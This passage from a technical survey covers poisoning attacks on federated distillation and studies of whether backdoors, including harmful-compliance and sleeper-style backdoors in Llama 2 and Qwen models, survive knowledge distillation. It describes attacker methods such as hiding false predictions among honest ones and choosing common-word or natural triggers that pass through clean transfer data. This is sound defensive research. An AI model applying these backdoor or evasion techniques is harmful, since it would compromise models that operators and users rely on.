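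CPA nevertheless did more damage to the trained model. Without an attack, Roux and colleagues' server model reached 80.2% accuracy on CINIC-10. With nine of 20 clients malicious, it reached 76.9% under random labels, 54.6% under LMA and 45.9% under CPA. CPA probably does more damage than LMA because it gives nearly every truck the same wrong label, which a student can learn as a rule, while LMA's choice varies from one truck to the next. These losses are compatible with the bound on false predictions, because nine clients who agree can overturn any honest lead below 0.82.

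Besides the honest predictions, CPA needs a pretrained model that already does the task well, a requirement Roux and colleagues call unrealistic. They used one to test how strong the attack could be. They suggest that an attacker could instead use the server's model from earlier rounds, which their scheme sends to every client.

### Cronus, the geometric median and ExpGuard

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. One such rule takes the median of each class's probability, but Roux and colleagues show that the result may not be a valid prediction. For the predictions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1), the medians are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9 instead of 1.

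Chang and colleagues proposed Cronus in 2019, before LMA and CPA existed, and tested it against flipped labels and attacks borrowed from federated averaging. For each input, the server finds the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most, which is the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix. Attackers who want to shift the average have to push in a common direction, which increases the variation along it. The server drops the quarter of the clients that lie furthest out along the direction it found, recomputes the direction for the rest, and drops more until half of the clients remain, then averages their predictions. Cronus therefore discards half of the predictions even if every client is honest, and Roux and colleagues report that it performs poorly without an attack.

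The geometric median is the prediction with the smallest total distance to all the clients' predictions:

$$\arg\min_{y} \sum_{k} \|y_k - y\|$$

The geometric median of the clients' predictions is always a valid set of probabilities. If eleven honest clients sent the same prediction and nine malicious ones sent another, the median would be the honest prediction. The more the honest clients disagree, the further the malicious ones can shift the median.

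Cronus and the geometric median treat each input separately, so a client that lies about thousands of images starts afresh on the next one. Roux and colleagues' answer to LMA and CPA is ExpGuard, in which the server keeps a weight $p_k$ for each client across rounds. In every round it computes an outlier score $\sigma_k$ from the client's predictions on the whole transfer set, updates the weight, and uses the new weights to form the targets:

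$$p_k \leftarrow p_k\, e^{-\sigma_k}, \qquad \text{target}(x) = \frac{\sum_k p_k\, y_k(x)}{\sum_k p_k}$$

Suppose 9 of 20 clients are malicious and score 2 in every round, while the honest clients score 1. The malicious clients' combined share then falls from 45% to 23% after one round and to 4% after three.

The table shows accuracies in per cent on CINIC-10 with nine of 20 clients malicious.

| Attack | Plain average | Cronus | Geometric median | ExpGuard |
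|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 76.9 | 76.6 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| LMA | 54.6 | 71.1 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| CPA | 45.9 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 79.2 |

Under CPA, accuracy with ExpGuard was within one percentage point of its level without an attack. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures with unreliable labels, LMA reduced accuracy from 69.0% to 40.3% with plain averaging, but only to 68.3% with ExpGuard. ExpGuard added at most 3.2 seconds of computation per round. All of these aggregation rules would take far more computation if applied to parameters, because a client sends ten or a hundred numbers per image but has millions of parameters.

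How the server scores clients matters more than its memory of earlier rounds. In the results above, the server scored each client by its distance from the average along the direction of greatest variation, a method based on Cronus's idea. When Roux and colleagues used the simple distance from the average instead, accuracy on CINIC-10 was 53.0% under LMA and 45.8% under CPA, no better than without a defence. Distance from the geometric median gave 73.8% and 71.9%, about the same as using the geometric median without client weights.

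A simple calculation suggests why the direction helps. If nine of 20 clients send a false prediction, the average lies 45% of the way from the honest group to the false one. If the two groups are 1 apart, honest clients are 0.45 from the average and malicious ones 0.55. An honest client that differs from its group by 0.35 in an unrelated direction is 0.57 from the average, so by simple distance it looks more suspicious than an attacker. Measuring only along the line between the groups removes this unrelated difference and leaves the 0.1 gap between honest and malicious clients, which adds up over tens of thousands of images.

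### False predictions that look honest

Honest clients are rarely completely certain, so a client that always gives a probability of 1 to an unlikely class is easy to identify. To evade detection, Roux and colleagues' HIPS (hiding in plain sight) attack restricts malicious clients to weighted averages of the honest clients' predictions for the same image. The most harmful such average for both LMA and CPA is always a single honest client's prediction, so for each image the malicious clients copy the honest prediction that does the most damage.

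ExpGuard is much less effective against these copies. The figures are accuracies in per cent under ExpGuard, again with nine of 20 clients malicious.

| Attack | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 80.2 | 66.8 |
| LMA | 77.4 | 57.2 |
| CPA | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| LMA with HIPS | 73.3 | 49.3 |
| CPA with HIPS | 72.9 | 46.4 |

Accuracy fell most on CIFAR-100, but the set-up was artificial. Roux and colleagues found no suitable public images for this task, so they also used the clients' training images as the transfer set.

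Against HIPS, plain averaging is slightly more accurate than ExpGuard. Averaging fixes the malicious clients' share of the vote at 45%, and HIPS weakens each malicious vote by keeping it within the range of honest predictions. A robust rule can increase the malicious share because it takes weight from clients that look unusual, which under HIPS may be honest ones. If it excluded three honest clients and no malicious ones, malicious clients would be nine of the remaining 17, a majority.

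The geometric median shows the problem most clearly. The nine malicious clients and the honest client they copy make ten identical predictions out of 20. Moving away from this shared point by a small distance adds that distance ten times and saves at most the same amount on each of the other ten predictions. The shared point therefore always minimises the total distance, and the attackers determine the outcome. In the truck example, suppose they copy a client that predicts 0.40 truck, 0.50 ship and 0.10 car:

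| | Truck | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest average | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Plain average of all 20 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Geometric median of all 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If the server then scored clients by their distance from the geometric median, the malicious ones would get a perfect score of zero on every image. Consistent with this, ExpGuard's accuracy on CINIC-10 under the two HIPS attacks was 67.9% and 66.2% with these scores, compared with 75.1% and 72.7% when the server used distance from the average.

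An operator doesn't know in advance which attack to expect, so Roux and colleagues judge each rule by its worst result. By this standard ExpGuard remains the better choice, since its lowest accuracy on CINIC-10 was 72.9%, compared with 45.9% for plain averaging. On CIFAR-100 the advantage is smaller. HIPS reduced ExpGuard to 46.4%, while LMA alone reduced plain averaging to 41.8%.

### When honest clients disagree

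In all these tests, the clients' data were IID, so an unusual prediction was a reasonable sign of a malicious client. With non-IID data, an unusual prediction may come from the only clients trained on examples of the correct class. Suppose 20 honest clients classify a photograph of a ship, but only eight of them have ships in their training data.

| | Ship | Truck | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clients with ships | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
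| Six clients with mostly trucks | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Six clients with mostly cars | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Median of each class | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The average is correct, but the median puts "ship" last because fewer than half of the clients recognise ships. ExpGuard could make such a mistake permanent, since clients with rare data may look unusual in every round.

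Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, studied LMA and CPA on non-IID data. Their server combines the clients' predictions to answer a query and does not train a student on them, but it faces the same problem of false probabilities. They derived a condition under which the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each class before averaging, still picks the class that the average of everyone's honest predictions would have picked. For $n$ clients, of which $f$ are malicious, the honest average must favour its top class over the next by at least

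$$2\,\sigma_x\left(\frac{\sqrt{6fn}}{n-2f} + \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_x$ measures how much the clients' honest predictions for the input $x$ disagree. It is the standard deviation of their honest probabilities for the class they disagree about most. With 17 clients, four of them malicious, the required lead is 5.6 times $\sigma_x$. If $\sigma_x$ is 0.1, the honest average needs a lead of 0.56. If $\sigma_x$ is 0.2, the required lead exceeds 1, which is impossible for probabilities, so the guarantee cannot apply.

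The experiments used these numbers of clients with moderately non-IID data (α = 0.5). The clients trained ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned DistilBERT to sort AG-News stories by topic. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy, in per cent, under any of six attacks.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, LMA | CIFAR-10, CPA | CIFAR-10, worst | AG-News, LMA | AG-News, CPA | AG-News, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.7 | 55.6 | 24.6 | 81.2 | 76.4 | 54.9 |
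| Median of each class | 53.8 | 52.3 | 27.8 | 75.9 | 74.1 | 53.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 62.5 | 59.7 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 76.4 | 55.3 |
| Geometric median | 63.3 | 59.7 | 25.4 | 80.9 | 76.6 | 52.6 |
| DeepSet-TM | 61.0 | 59.4 | 48.2 | 79.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

On AG-News, no simple robust rule was clearly better than the plain average. On CIFAR-10, the geometric median and the trimmed mean gained about four points under LMA and CPA but little in the worst case, and the median was worse than the average under both attacks.

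The choice of aggregation rule mattered more when the clients' data differed more. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.3 and three of ten clients malicious, the plain average reached 75.1% accuracy when the attackers flipped their logits, while the median reached 45.6%. Under LMA, the average fell to 42.5%, while the median reached 52.4% and the geometric median 62.6%. A rule that helps against one attack can therefore lower accuracy by about 30 points under another, compared with plain averaging.

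Other attacks in these tests were stronger than LMA and CPA. Dhasade and colleagues' own attack, SIA (strongest inverted attack), targets the second most likely class, as PCFDLA does, because that class is the easiest to push into first place. Suppose nine of 20 clients are malicious, and the honest clients' average prediction for three classes is 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02, where the first class is right. If the malicious clients vote for the last class, the combined average is 0.48, 0.06 and 0.46, so the right class still wins. If they vote for the second, the average is 0.48, 0.51 and 0.01, and the second class wins. In another attack, the attacker knows the server's rule and adjusts the false predictions by gradient descent until the combined answer is wrong. This attack produced almost all of the worst results for the simple rules.

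DeepSet-TM, a defence by Dhasade and colleagues, learns to combine clients' predictions. A small neural network processes each client's prediction, the server takes a trimmed mean of the results, and a second network turns this mean into the final answer. During training, randomly chosen clients send false predictions optimised to cause errors, and the networks learn to answer correctly anyway. DeepSet-TM raised the worst result by 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on AG-News, but only five on CIFAR-100. It needs labelled data on the server, so Dhasade and colleagues reserved a tenth of each training set for this purpose. They did not test whether its answers make good targets for training a student model.

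Dhasade and colleagues also explain why ExpGuard does not suit their setting. Different clients may be malicious on each query, so a client's past behaviour is little help in judging its next answer. Cross-device federations have a similar problem when each phone joins only once, because the server can judge a phone only by its predictions in that round. ExpGuard is better suited to a group of hospitals, where the same clients can take part in many rounds.

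### Comparing models by logit fingerprints

A server that still averages parameters can also use model outputs to choose between clients. Krum, an established robust rule for federated averaging, scores each client by the total squared distance between its parameters and those of its nearest neighbors, and keeps the client with the lowest score. Multi-Krum keeps several low-scoring clients and averages their parameters. Both require all clients to use the same architecture. *LIBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) replaces the parameters in this comparison with a fingerprint of each model's outputs.

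To make a fingerprint, a client creates ten inputs for each class by starting from random noise and adjusting it to maximize the logit its model gives that class. It then records the average logits for each class's inputs. For ten classes, the fingerprint has 100 numbers, while the largest model tested had 4.9 million parameters. Creating the inputs took 78% to 217% as long as a round of local training.

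The next table gives results in per cent for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with IID data and two malicious clients among the ten in each round. One attack planted a backdoor triggered by a single pixel. The other relabelled four classes as four others, and its success rate is the share of pictures from the original four that the model mislabelled as intended.

| Rule | Backdoor, clean accuracy | Backdoor, attack success | Relabelling, clean accuracy | Relabelling, attack success |
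|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 82.8 | 99.9 | 60.9 | 63.6 |
| Multi-Krum on parameters | 77.2 | 10.7 | 77.5 | 11.3 |
| Multi-Krum on fingerprints | 81.1 | 10.3 | 81.0 | 5.6 |

Fingerprints worked at least as well as parameters here. Tijani and colleagues also compared the two methods on identical client updates and found that they ranked malicious clients almost equally well.

The server averages the parameters of the clients it selects, so this is not distillation. But fingerprints have the same size for every architecture, so a hybrid scheme such as FedDF could in principle use them to choose its teachers. Tijani and colleagues did not test this or any other mixture of architectures. Fingerprints are less useful in a prediction-only scheme, because its server can already compare the clients' outputs on the transfer set.

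Fingerprints are also less effective when honest clients disagree. Tijani and colleagues prove that Multi-Krum admits no malicious client in this set-up if the distance between every malicious fingerprint and every honest one is at least 1.16 times the largest distance between any two honest ones. Non-IID data push honest fingerprints apart, which makes this condition harder to meet, but all the tests used IID data.

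Clients also compute their own fingerprints, so a malicious client could send a forged one with its poisoned parameters. It could instead train a backdoor that leaves the fingerprint unchanged. The model has 4.9 million parameters and the fingerprint only 100 numbers, so the attacker could change the model in millions of directions without altering the fingerprint. Tijani and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but did not test them.

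### Accuracy and backdoors

The results for federated averaging and Multi-Krum also show that clean accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor. Relabelling lowered the averaged model's clean accuracy to 60.9%, which any operator would notice. The backdoored model misclassified practically every picture with the trigger, but its clean accuracy was 82.8%, higher than that of either version of Multi-Krum. An operator who compared these three models on ordinary test images would therefore choose the backdoored model.

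A backdoor changes the model's answers only for inputs that contain the trigger, so the accuracies that Roux and colleagues and Dhasade and colleagues measured do not show whether their rules would stop a backdoor.

Cronus, the geometric median and ExpGuard can all miss a backdoored model because they compare clients only by their predictions on the transfer set. A client with such a model can send honest predictions on every clean input, which gives the server no basis for reducing that client's weight.

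## Whether a backdoor passes through distillation on clean data

A client whose model answers every clean input honestly is hard to detect, but it may also be harmless. If the server's model only ever sees those honest answers, it has no obvious way to learn what the client's model does when the trigger appears. This filter argument is the main reason to expect distillation to stop backdoors. For one teacher and one student, it has four premises:

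1. The transfer set contains no input with the trigger.
2. The teacher behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.
3. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the transfer set.
4. The student has no backdoor when distillation begins.

By this reasoning, the student does not acquire the backdoor. In the earlier traffic-sign example, the teacher misreads only stop signs with a blue cap. If the transfer set has no pictures of such signs, the student is trained only on correct readings of stop signs.

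Hinton and colleagues' student model learned to recognise the digit 3 from its teacher's outputs on other digits, so a teacher's outputs on clean inputs might also contain information about a trigger. The argument that a backdoor won't pass through clean data because the teacher behaves normally on it holds only if all the teacher's probabilities are the same as a clean model's. An operator can usually check only whether the teacher's top answer is right.

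### Cleansing image classifiers

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, based a defence on this argument. An operator who has downloaded a suspicious classifier distils it into a student on a few thousand unlabelled images, then uses only the student. They tested this on ResNet-18 classifiers with six kinds of backdoor, training 14 models for each kind and giving the operator 2,500 images. The figures are averages in per cent.

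| Dataset | Attack success, teacher | Attack success, student | Clean accuracy, teacher | Clean accuracy, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2 | 3.7 | 92.7 | 91.6 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.5 | 0.5 | 97.9 | 97.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data removed backdoors less reliably than distillation. Two of the six attacks poison images without changing their labels. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 models on 2,500 clean, labelled images reduced one attack's success rate to 5.4% but left the other's at 97.1%. Distillation without labels reduced both rates to below 2%.

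The experiment doesn't quite match the argument, because the student started as a copy of the teacher with about a fifth of its weights replaced by random values, ranging from 1% in the first layers to 27% in the last blocks. An exact copy would already match the teacher on every image, so distillation would leave it unchanged, backdoor included. The random weights therefore helped remove the backdoor. But these students lost their backdoors despite starting with about four-fifths of the teacher's weights, so the student's initial weights don't always have to be entirely clean.

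The choice of transfer set affected backdoor removal more than it affected accuracy in most of the FedDF tests. When Pang and colleagues cleansed the CIFAR-10 models with other images, average attack success was 18.0% with traffic signs, 15.3% with Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs of many kinds of object), and 9.7% with 20,000 images from 1,000 classes. Cleansing largely failed in two cases. A backdoor triggered by a slight warping of the image still succeeded 83.9% of the time with traffic signs, and one triggered by a faint noise pattern succeeded 61.8% of the time with Tiny-ImageNet.

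For three of the attacks, adding more images from outside the original domain made the result worse. Pang and colleagues suggest that some photographs from the internet contain light noise similar to the triggers. If so, the transfer set contained approximate triggers by accident.

### Standard backdoors in Llama 2

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models. They took six Llama 2 models with backdoors from earlier research. Each backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a rare token or the phrase "Current year: 2024". They distilled each model into a clean Llama 2 Chat 7B by matching logits on Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and tried 300 harmful requests with and without the trigger. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to harmful replies.

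| Backdoor | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, no trigger | Student, trigger | Student, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 23.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| MTBA | 10.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CTBA | 36.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Sleeper | 21.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| VPI | 19.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| RLHF-p | 93.3 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The trigger raised no student's compliance rate by more than three percentage points (nine requests). But five of the six teachers had weak backdoors, so there was little to transfer. The RLHF-p result is the most convincing, because a backdoor that worked 93% of the time in the teacher practically disappeared in the student.

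De Muri and colleagues attribute these results to the choice of triggers. Attackers usually pick rare tokens so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. These tokens appeared in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or not at all. They argue that this gives a false sense of security, because an attacker who expects distillation can choose different triggers.

### Triggers built from ordinary words

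De Muri and colleagues' own attack, T-MTB (transferable multi-token backdoor), uses a trigger of several words, three in most tests. The attacker guesses which dataset the victim will use for distillation and chooses words that each appear often in it but rarely appear together. The teacher then learns to misbehave on prompts that contain all the words at random positions.

The teacher's training data also include ordinary instructions with normal answers, but the attacker removes any that contain even one of the trigger words. The teacher therefore never sees a single trigger word paired with a normal answer, which probably helps the attack. A single trigger word shifts the teacher's output probabilities slightly towards the attacker's behaviour, though the teacher's text still looks normal. A student trained to match those probabilities learns this small shift for each trigger word.

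In an invented example, an attacker wants replies in French. On an ordinary prompt, the logit for starting in French is 5 below the one for starting in English, which gives French a probability of 0.7%. If each of three trigger words raises the French logit by 2, a prompt with one of them has a 4.7% chance of a French reply, and a prompt with all three has a 73% chance. The student can learn the effect of each word from separate prompts, without seeing all three together.

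De Muri and colleagues tested this explanation by removing every Alpaca instruction that contained a trigger word and then putting them back in stages. The backdoor transferred better as they put more instructions back, and most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one trigger word.

The experiments tested two backdoors, one that produces harmful replies and one that produces replies in French. The triggers were chosen for the Alpaca dataset, and the students were distilled on the same dataset. The figures are percentages of the students' replies. In the teachers, the backdoors worked 83% to 98% of the time.

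| Teacher and student | Harmful, trigger | Harmful, no trigger | French, trigger | French, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3 | 5.1 | 62.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 21.1 | 68.6 | 3.3 |

The French backdoor clearly transferred to all three students. The results for harmful replies were mixed. The Mistral student complied with harmful requests just as often without the trigger, so distillation had weakened its safety training in general without giving it a backdoor. The Llama 2 student complied 20 percentage points more often when the trigger was present, compared with an increase of at most three points for the standard backdoors.

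The attack depends on how well the attacker guesses what data will be used for distillation. With Llama 3 models, a trigger chosen for Alpaca reached a 23.9% success rate after distillation on Alpaca, but only 7.8% on ShareGPT, a set of real conversations, and 8.9% on programming tasks. The two lower figures are no evidence of a backdoor, because students of a clean teacher gave harmful replies about 10% of the time without any trigger, though De Muri and colleagues count them as transfer. Choosing triggers for all three datasets raised the success rate to 59.9% on ShareGPT and 36.9% on programming tasks, but lowered it to 16.9% on Alpaca.

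### Triggers that clean images already contain

In image classification, an attacker can use a feature that every large collection of photographs contains. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, chose the variance of an image's brightness, which is high when it has strong contrast:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{hw-1} \sum_{j=1}^{h} \sum_{k=1}^{w} \big(G_{jk}(x) - E(x)\big)^2$$

Here $G_{jk}(x)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $j$ and column $k$, $E(x)$ is the average brightness, and $h$ and $w$ are the image's height and width. The attacker relabels the 1% of training images with the highest variance as the target class. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker raises an image's contrast until its variance exceeds the cutoff for that 1%.

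The backdoor survives because the transfer set also contains high-contrast images. The teacher assigns them to the target class and the student learns to do the same, so the teacher's labels in effect poison the student's training data. In a second version of the attack, the attacker cannot change labels, but distorts some images of the target class to make them hard to recognise, raises their contrast, and lowers the contrast of high-variance images in other classes. This leaves contrast as the only consistent feature for the model to learn.

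The next table compares the attack success rates (%) of INK on CIFAR-10 with those of WaNet and LIRA, two attacks that use artificial triggers.

| Attack | Teacher | Student, same set-up | Student, other architecture | Student, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 98.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| LIRA | 95.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| INK, relabelled images | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| INK, original labels | 98.9 | 94.3 | 95.1 | 98.8 |

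The relabelling version was less consistent on traffic signs, with a success rate of 85.3% when teacher and student had the same architecture and data.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, automated the search for natural triggers. In their method, DAR (discover and relabel), the attacker chooses one aspect of an image, such as the four-by-four square of pixels in the bottom-right corner. The attacker then looks for the version of it that the most images approximately share. If $\phi(x)$ is that aspect of image $x$ and $d$ measures distance, the attacker picks

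$$p^* = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathrm{quantile}_{\rho}\big(\{d(\phi(x), p)\}_{x}\big)$$

For each candidate $p$, the quantile is the radius that contains a share $\rho$ of the images. The candidate with the smallest radius, $p^*$, is the most typical corner. The attacker relabels the images inside this radius as the target class and triggers the backdoor by pasting $p^*$ into the corner of any picture. A second version uses the image's low frequencies, which describe its coarse pattern of light and dark.

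Lee and colleagues distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on clean ImageNet pictures. The figures are again percentages.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, teacher | Attack success, teacher | Attack success, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | – | – |
| BadNets (patch) | 76.5 | 99.1 | 0.1 |
| Blend (faint overlay) | 76.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Refool (reflection) | 75.7 | 97.7 | 0.8 |
| DAR, corner (5% relabelled) | 73.1 | 99.95 | 96.2 |
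| DAR, frequency (3% relabelled) | 74.6 | 100 | 96.7 |

The results for the first three attacks support the filter argument on a much larger dataset than CIFAR-10, but the DAR results show that the argument fails when ordinary images contain the trigger. Lee and colleagues also examined the network channels that contribute most to the backdoor. For DAR, these channels were active on clean images, so distillation on clean images taught the student to use them. The channels were much less active on clean images when the trigger was artificial.

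When the attack succeeds, the teacher gives wrong answers on clean data, which can reveal the attack. If the teacher misclassified every image with a typical corner (5% of the images), its accuracy should fall by about 0.05 × 76.7 = 3.8 points, and it fell by 3.6. The target class would also receive about 5% of all predictions instead of the 0.1% expected with 1,000 classes, which an operator could notice by counting the predictions for each class. INK is harder to catch this way, because relabelling 1% of the images on CIFAR-10 raises the target class's share only from 10% to 10.9%.

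True labels partly counteract the backdoor. Lee and colleagues trained their student models on a mixture of the teacher's outputs and the true labels. When they reduced the weight of the teacher's outputs from 0.7 to 0.5 for a smaller pair of models, the success rate of the corner version of the backdoor fell from 94.8% to 52.5%, but the frequency version still reached 94.8%. Most server-side distillation uses unlabelled transfer sets, so it lacks this protection.

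Both versions succeeded 100% of the time when the transfer set came from COCO, another photograph collection. When it came from 50 ImageNet classes, the success rate was at least 94.7% if they included the target class and zero if they did not. Lee and colleagues attribute the zero to a lack of images that match the rule. That explanation is incomplete, since pictures of other classes should also have typical corners, and the teacher would assign those pictures to the target class. The student may simply never have learned to predict a class outside its 50.

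### Whether a different architecture helps

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, report that students retain more of the backdoor when their architecture is similar to the teacher's. Their evidence comes from feature distillation, where the student learns from more than the teacher's outputs. If the student receives only outputs, its architecture should make little difference to whether the backdoor transfers.

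They chose two attacks, CKD and LBA, that were designed to survive being passed on to another model. Their defence, RobustKD, reduces the variance of the teacher's features before the student copies them, because backdoored models had unusually variable features. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on CIFAR-100 for students of a WideResNet 28-4. The two numbers in each WideResNet's name are its depth and width.

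| Student | CKD, ordinary | LBA, ordinary | CKD, RobustKD | LBA, RobustKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet 16-4 | 96.1 | 74.6 | 13.3 | 1.6 |
| WideResNet 28-2 | 94.1 | 80.1 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| WideResNet 16-2 | 90.2 | 80.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-56 | 93.6 | 72.8 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

The first two students share either the teacher's width or its depth, and Chen and colleagues count them as similar to the teacher. Under ordinary distillation, the differences between these students and the other two were small and inconsistent in direction. The similar students clearly retained more in only one case, CKD after RobustKD. They were also larger than the other two, which may explain part of that difference.

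With natural triggers, giving the student a different architecture from the teacher's offers little protection, even when the student learns only from predictions and labels. INK worked as well on a GoogLeNet student as on one with the teacher's architecture. When Lee and colleagues distilled their ResNet-50 into other architectures, the attack succeeded 85% to 90% of the time with an EfficientNetV2 and 88% to 96% with DeiT-Tiny, a transformer.

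### Sampled text against logits

The kind of output the student learns from matters much more. De Muri and colleagues used logit distillation. In sequence distillation, the teacher instead writes text, and the student trains on it as if a person had written it. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two methods on the same 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public set of instructions.

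Their teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, had a backdoor that made them refuse requests containing a trigger. One trigger was the rare word "BadMagic", and another was a set of three common words in the style of T-MTB ("name", "difference" and "many"). The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests, and the table shows the percentage that the students refused.

| Student | Rare word, sampled text | Rare word, logits | Common words, sampled text | Common words, logits |
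|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.5 | 16.5 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 2.5 | 41.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

Students trained on sampled text did not acquire the backdoor. Every student trained on logits did, and the effect was far stronger when the trigger used common words. Without a trigger, these students refused only 3% to 6% of requests.

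If a teacher gives a refusal a 1% chance on clean prompts, sampled replies contain one only about once in a hundred prompts, while the logits show the increased probability every time. Mansurov and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to produce the exact refusal sentence from the backdoor's training data. On clean prompts, the Qwen teacher's average log-probability per token was −0.27, equivalent to a probability of 76% per token. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B averaged −4.95, or 0.7%, on prompts containing a trigger it had not been trained to respond to. The teacher's average is high mostly because the later tokens are easy to predict once the sentence has begun, and it refused only about 5% of clean requests. Even so, its probabilities on clean prompts were plainly different from a clean model's.

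The transfer of rare triggers conflicts with the Llama 2 results. Mansurov and colleagues describe those earlier tests as sequence distillation, which would explain the difference, but De Muri and colleagues also matched logits. The difference more likely comes from the behaviour being triggered, because every chat model already refuses some requests, whereas the Llama 2 student had to unlearn its training against harmful replies.

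The larger Qwen students may also have learned to refuse requests with any out-of-place word, which would be broader than the original backdoor. In 14 of 60 refusals, their replies included an objection to the trigger itself, such as that "BadMagic" isn't valid in a database query. Mansurov and colleagues did not test a different odd word, and they ran most of their experiments only once.

The measured attack success rate depended heavily on the test used. The usual test checks for the exact refusal sentence from the teacher's training, and it gave a rate of zero for every student because the students paraphrased their refusals. A language model acting as judge detected the refusals. An operator relying on the exact-match test would have concluded that distillation had removed the backdoor.

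### Hidden traits in unrelated data

Logit distillation passed on some backdoors even when the transfer set was unrelated to the trigger. A possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data that appear unrelated to them. According to Mansurov and colleagues' summary of Cloud and colleagues (2025), traits passed through number sequences generated by the teacher, even after filtering, but only if teacher and student shared a base model.

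A short calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose the teacher is the student's own starting model with its parameters changed by a small amount $\Delta$. On the transfer set, the two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A step of gradient descent on the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^T J\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

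$$\Delta^T\big(\eta J^T J \Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

Imitating the teacher on any inputs therefore never moves the student's parameters away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. If the teacher and student start from different base models, $\Delta$ no longer describes the difference between them and the calculation fails.

A student that moves towards the teacher does not necessarily acquire its backdoor. If $K$ is the Jacobian for triggered inputs, the backdoor changed the teacher's outputs on them by $K\Delta$, while the student's step changes its own by $\eta K J^T J\Delta$, and the two changes need not match. If the backdoor did not change the teacher's outputs on the transfer set, $J\Delta$ is zero and the student does not change.

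Mansurov and colleagues tested both kinds of trait with number sequences. They trained a Qwen3-1.7B teacher on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, the science benchmark, and had it continue lists of numbers. A Qwen3-0.6B student trained only on these lists improved from 50.0% to 56.3% on the test questions, compared with 47.4% after training on lists from an unmodified teacher. The student and teacher were different models from the same family, so traits may transfer without a shared base model. The Gemma students hardly changed, though the larger one had little room to improve.

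Students trained on the sampled numbers did not acquire the refusal backdoor. Their refusal rate averaged 2.1% across all triggers and students, compared with 2.2% for the unmodified models. When students matched the teacher's logits on the same numbers, the average rose to 9.9%. The highest rate was 35.0%, for Gemma-4B with the trigger "86465". The lists contained no number that long, but they contained the trigger's digits, so the student may have learned from parts of the trigger, as it does with T-MTB.

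On Dolly's questions, students with the same size and base model as the teacher acquired more of the backdoor through logits than smaller students did, with all four triggers and in both model families. This would be expected if a shared starting point helps the backdoor transfer, but the smaller models may also just learn less. So far, the evidence that subliminal learning extends to triggered behaviour comes only from single runs of logit distillation.

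### When the argument holds

One version of the filter argument can be proved without an experiment. The trained student depends only on its starting parameters, the transfer inputs, the teacher's outputs on them, and the training procedure with its random choices. If a backdoored teacher gives exactly the same outputs on the transfer set as a clean one, and the other factors are the same, both teachers produce the same student. The backdoored teacher therefore cannot give the student a higher attack success rate than the clean one would, whatever the trigger or architecture.

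For a single teacher, the argument therefore holds under these conditions:

- On every transfer input, all the outputs that the student trains on match those of a clean teacher. This includes inputs that contain part of the trigger or a natural version of it.
- The student receives nothing else from the teacher, such as internal features.
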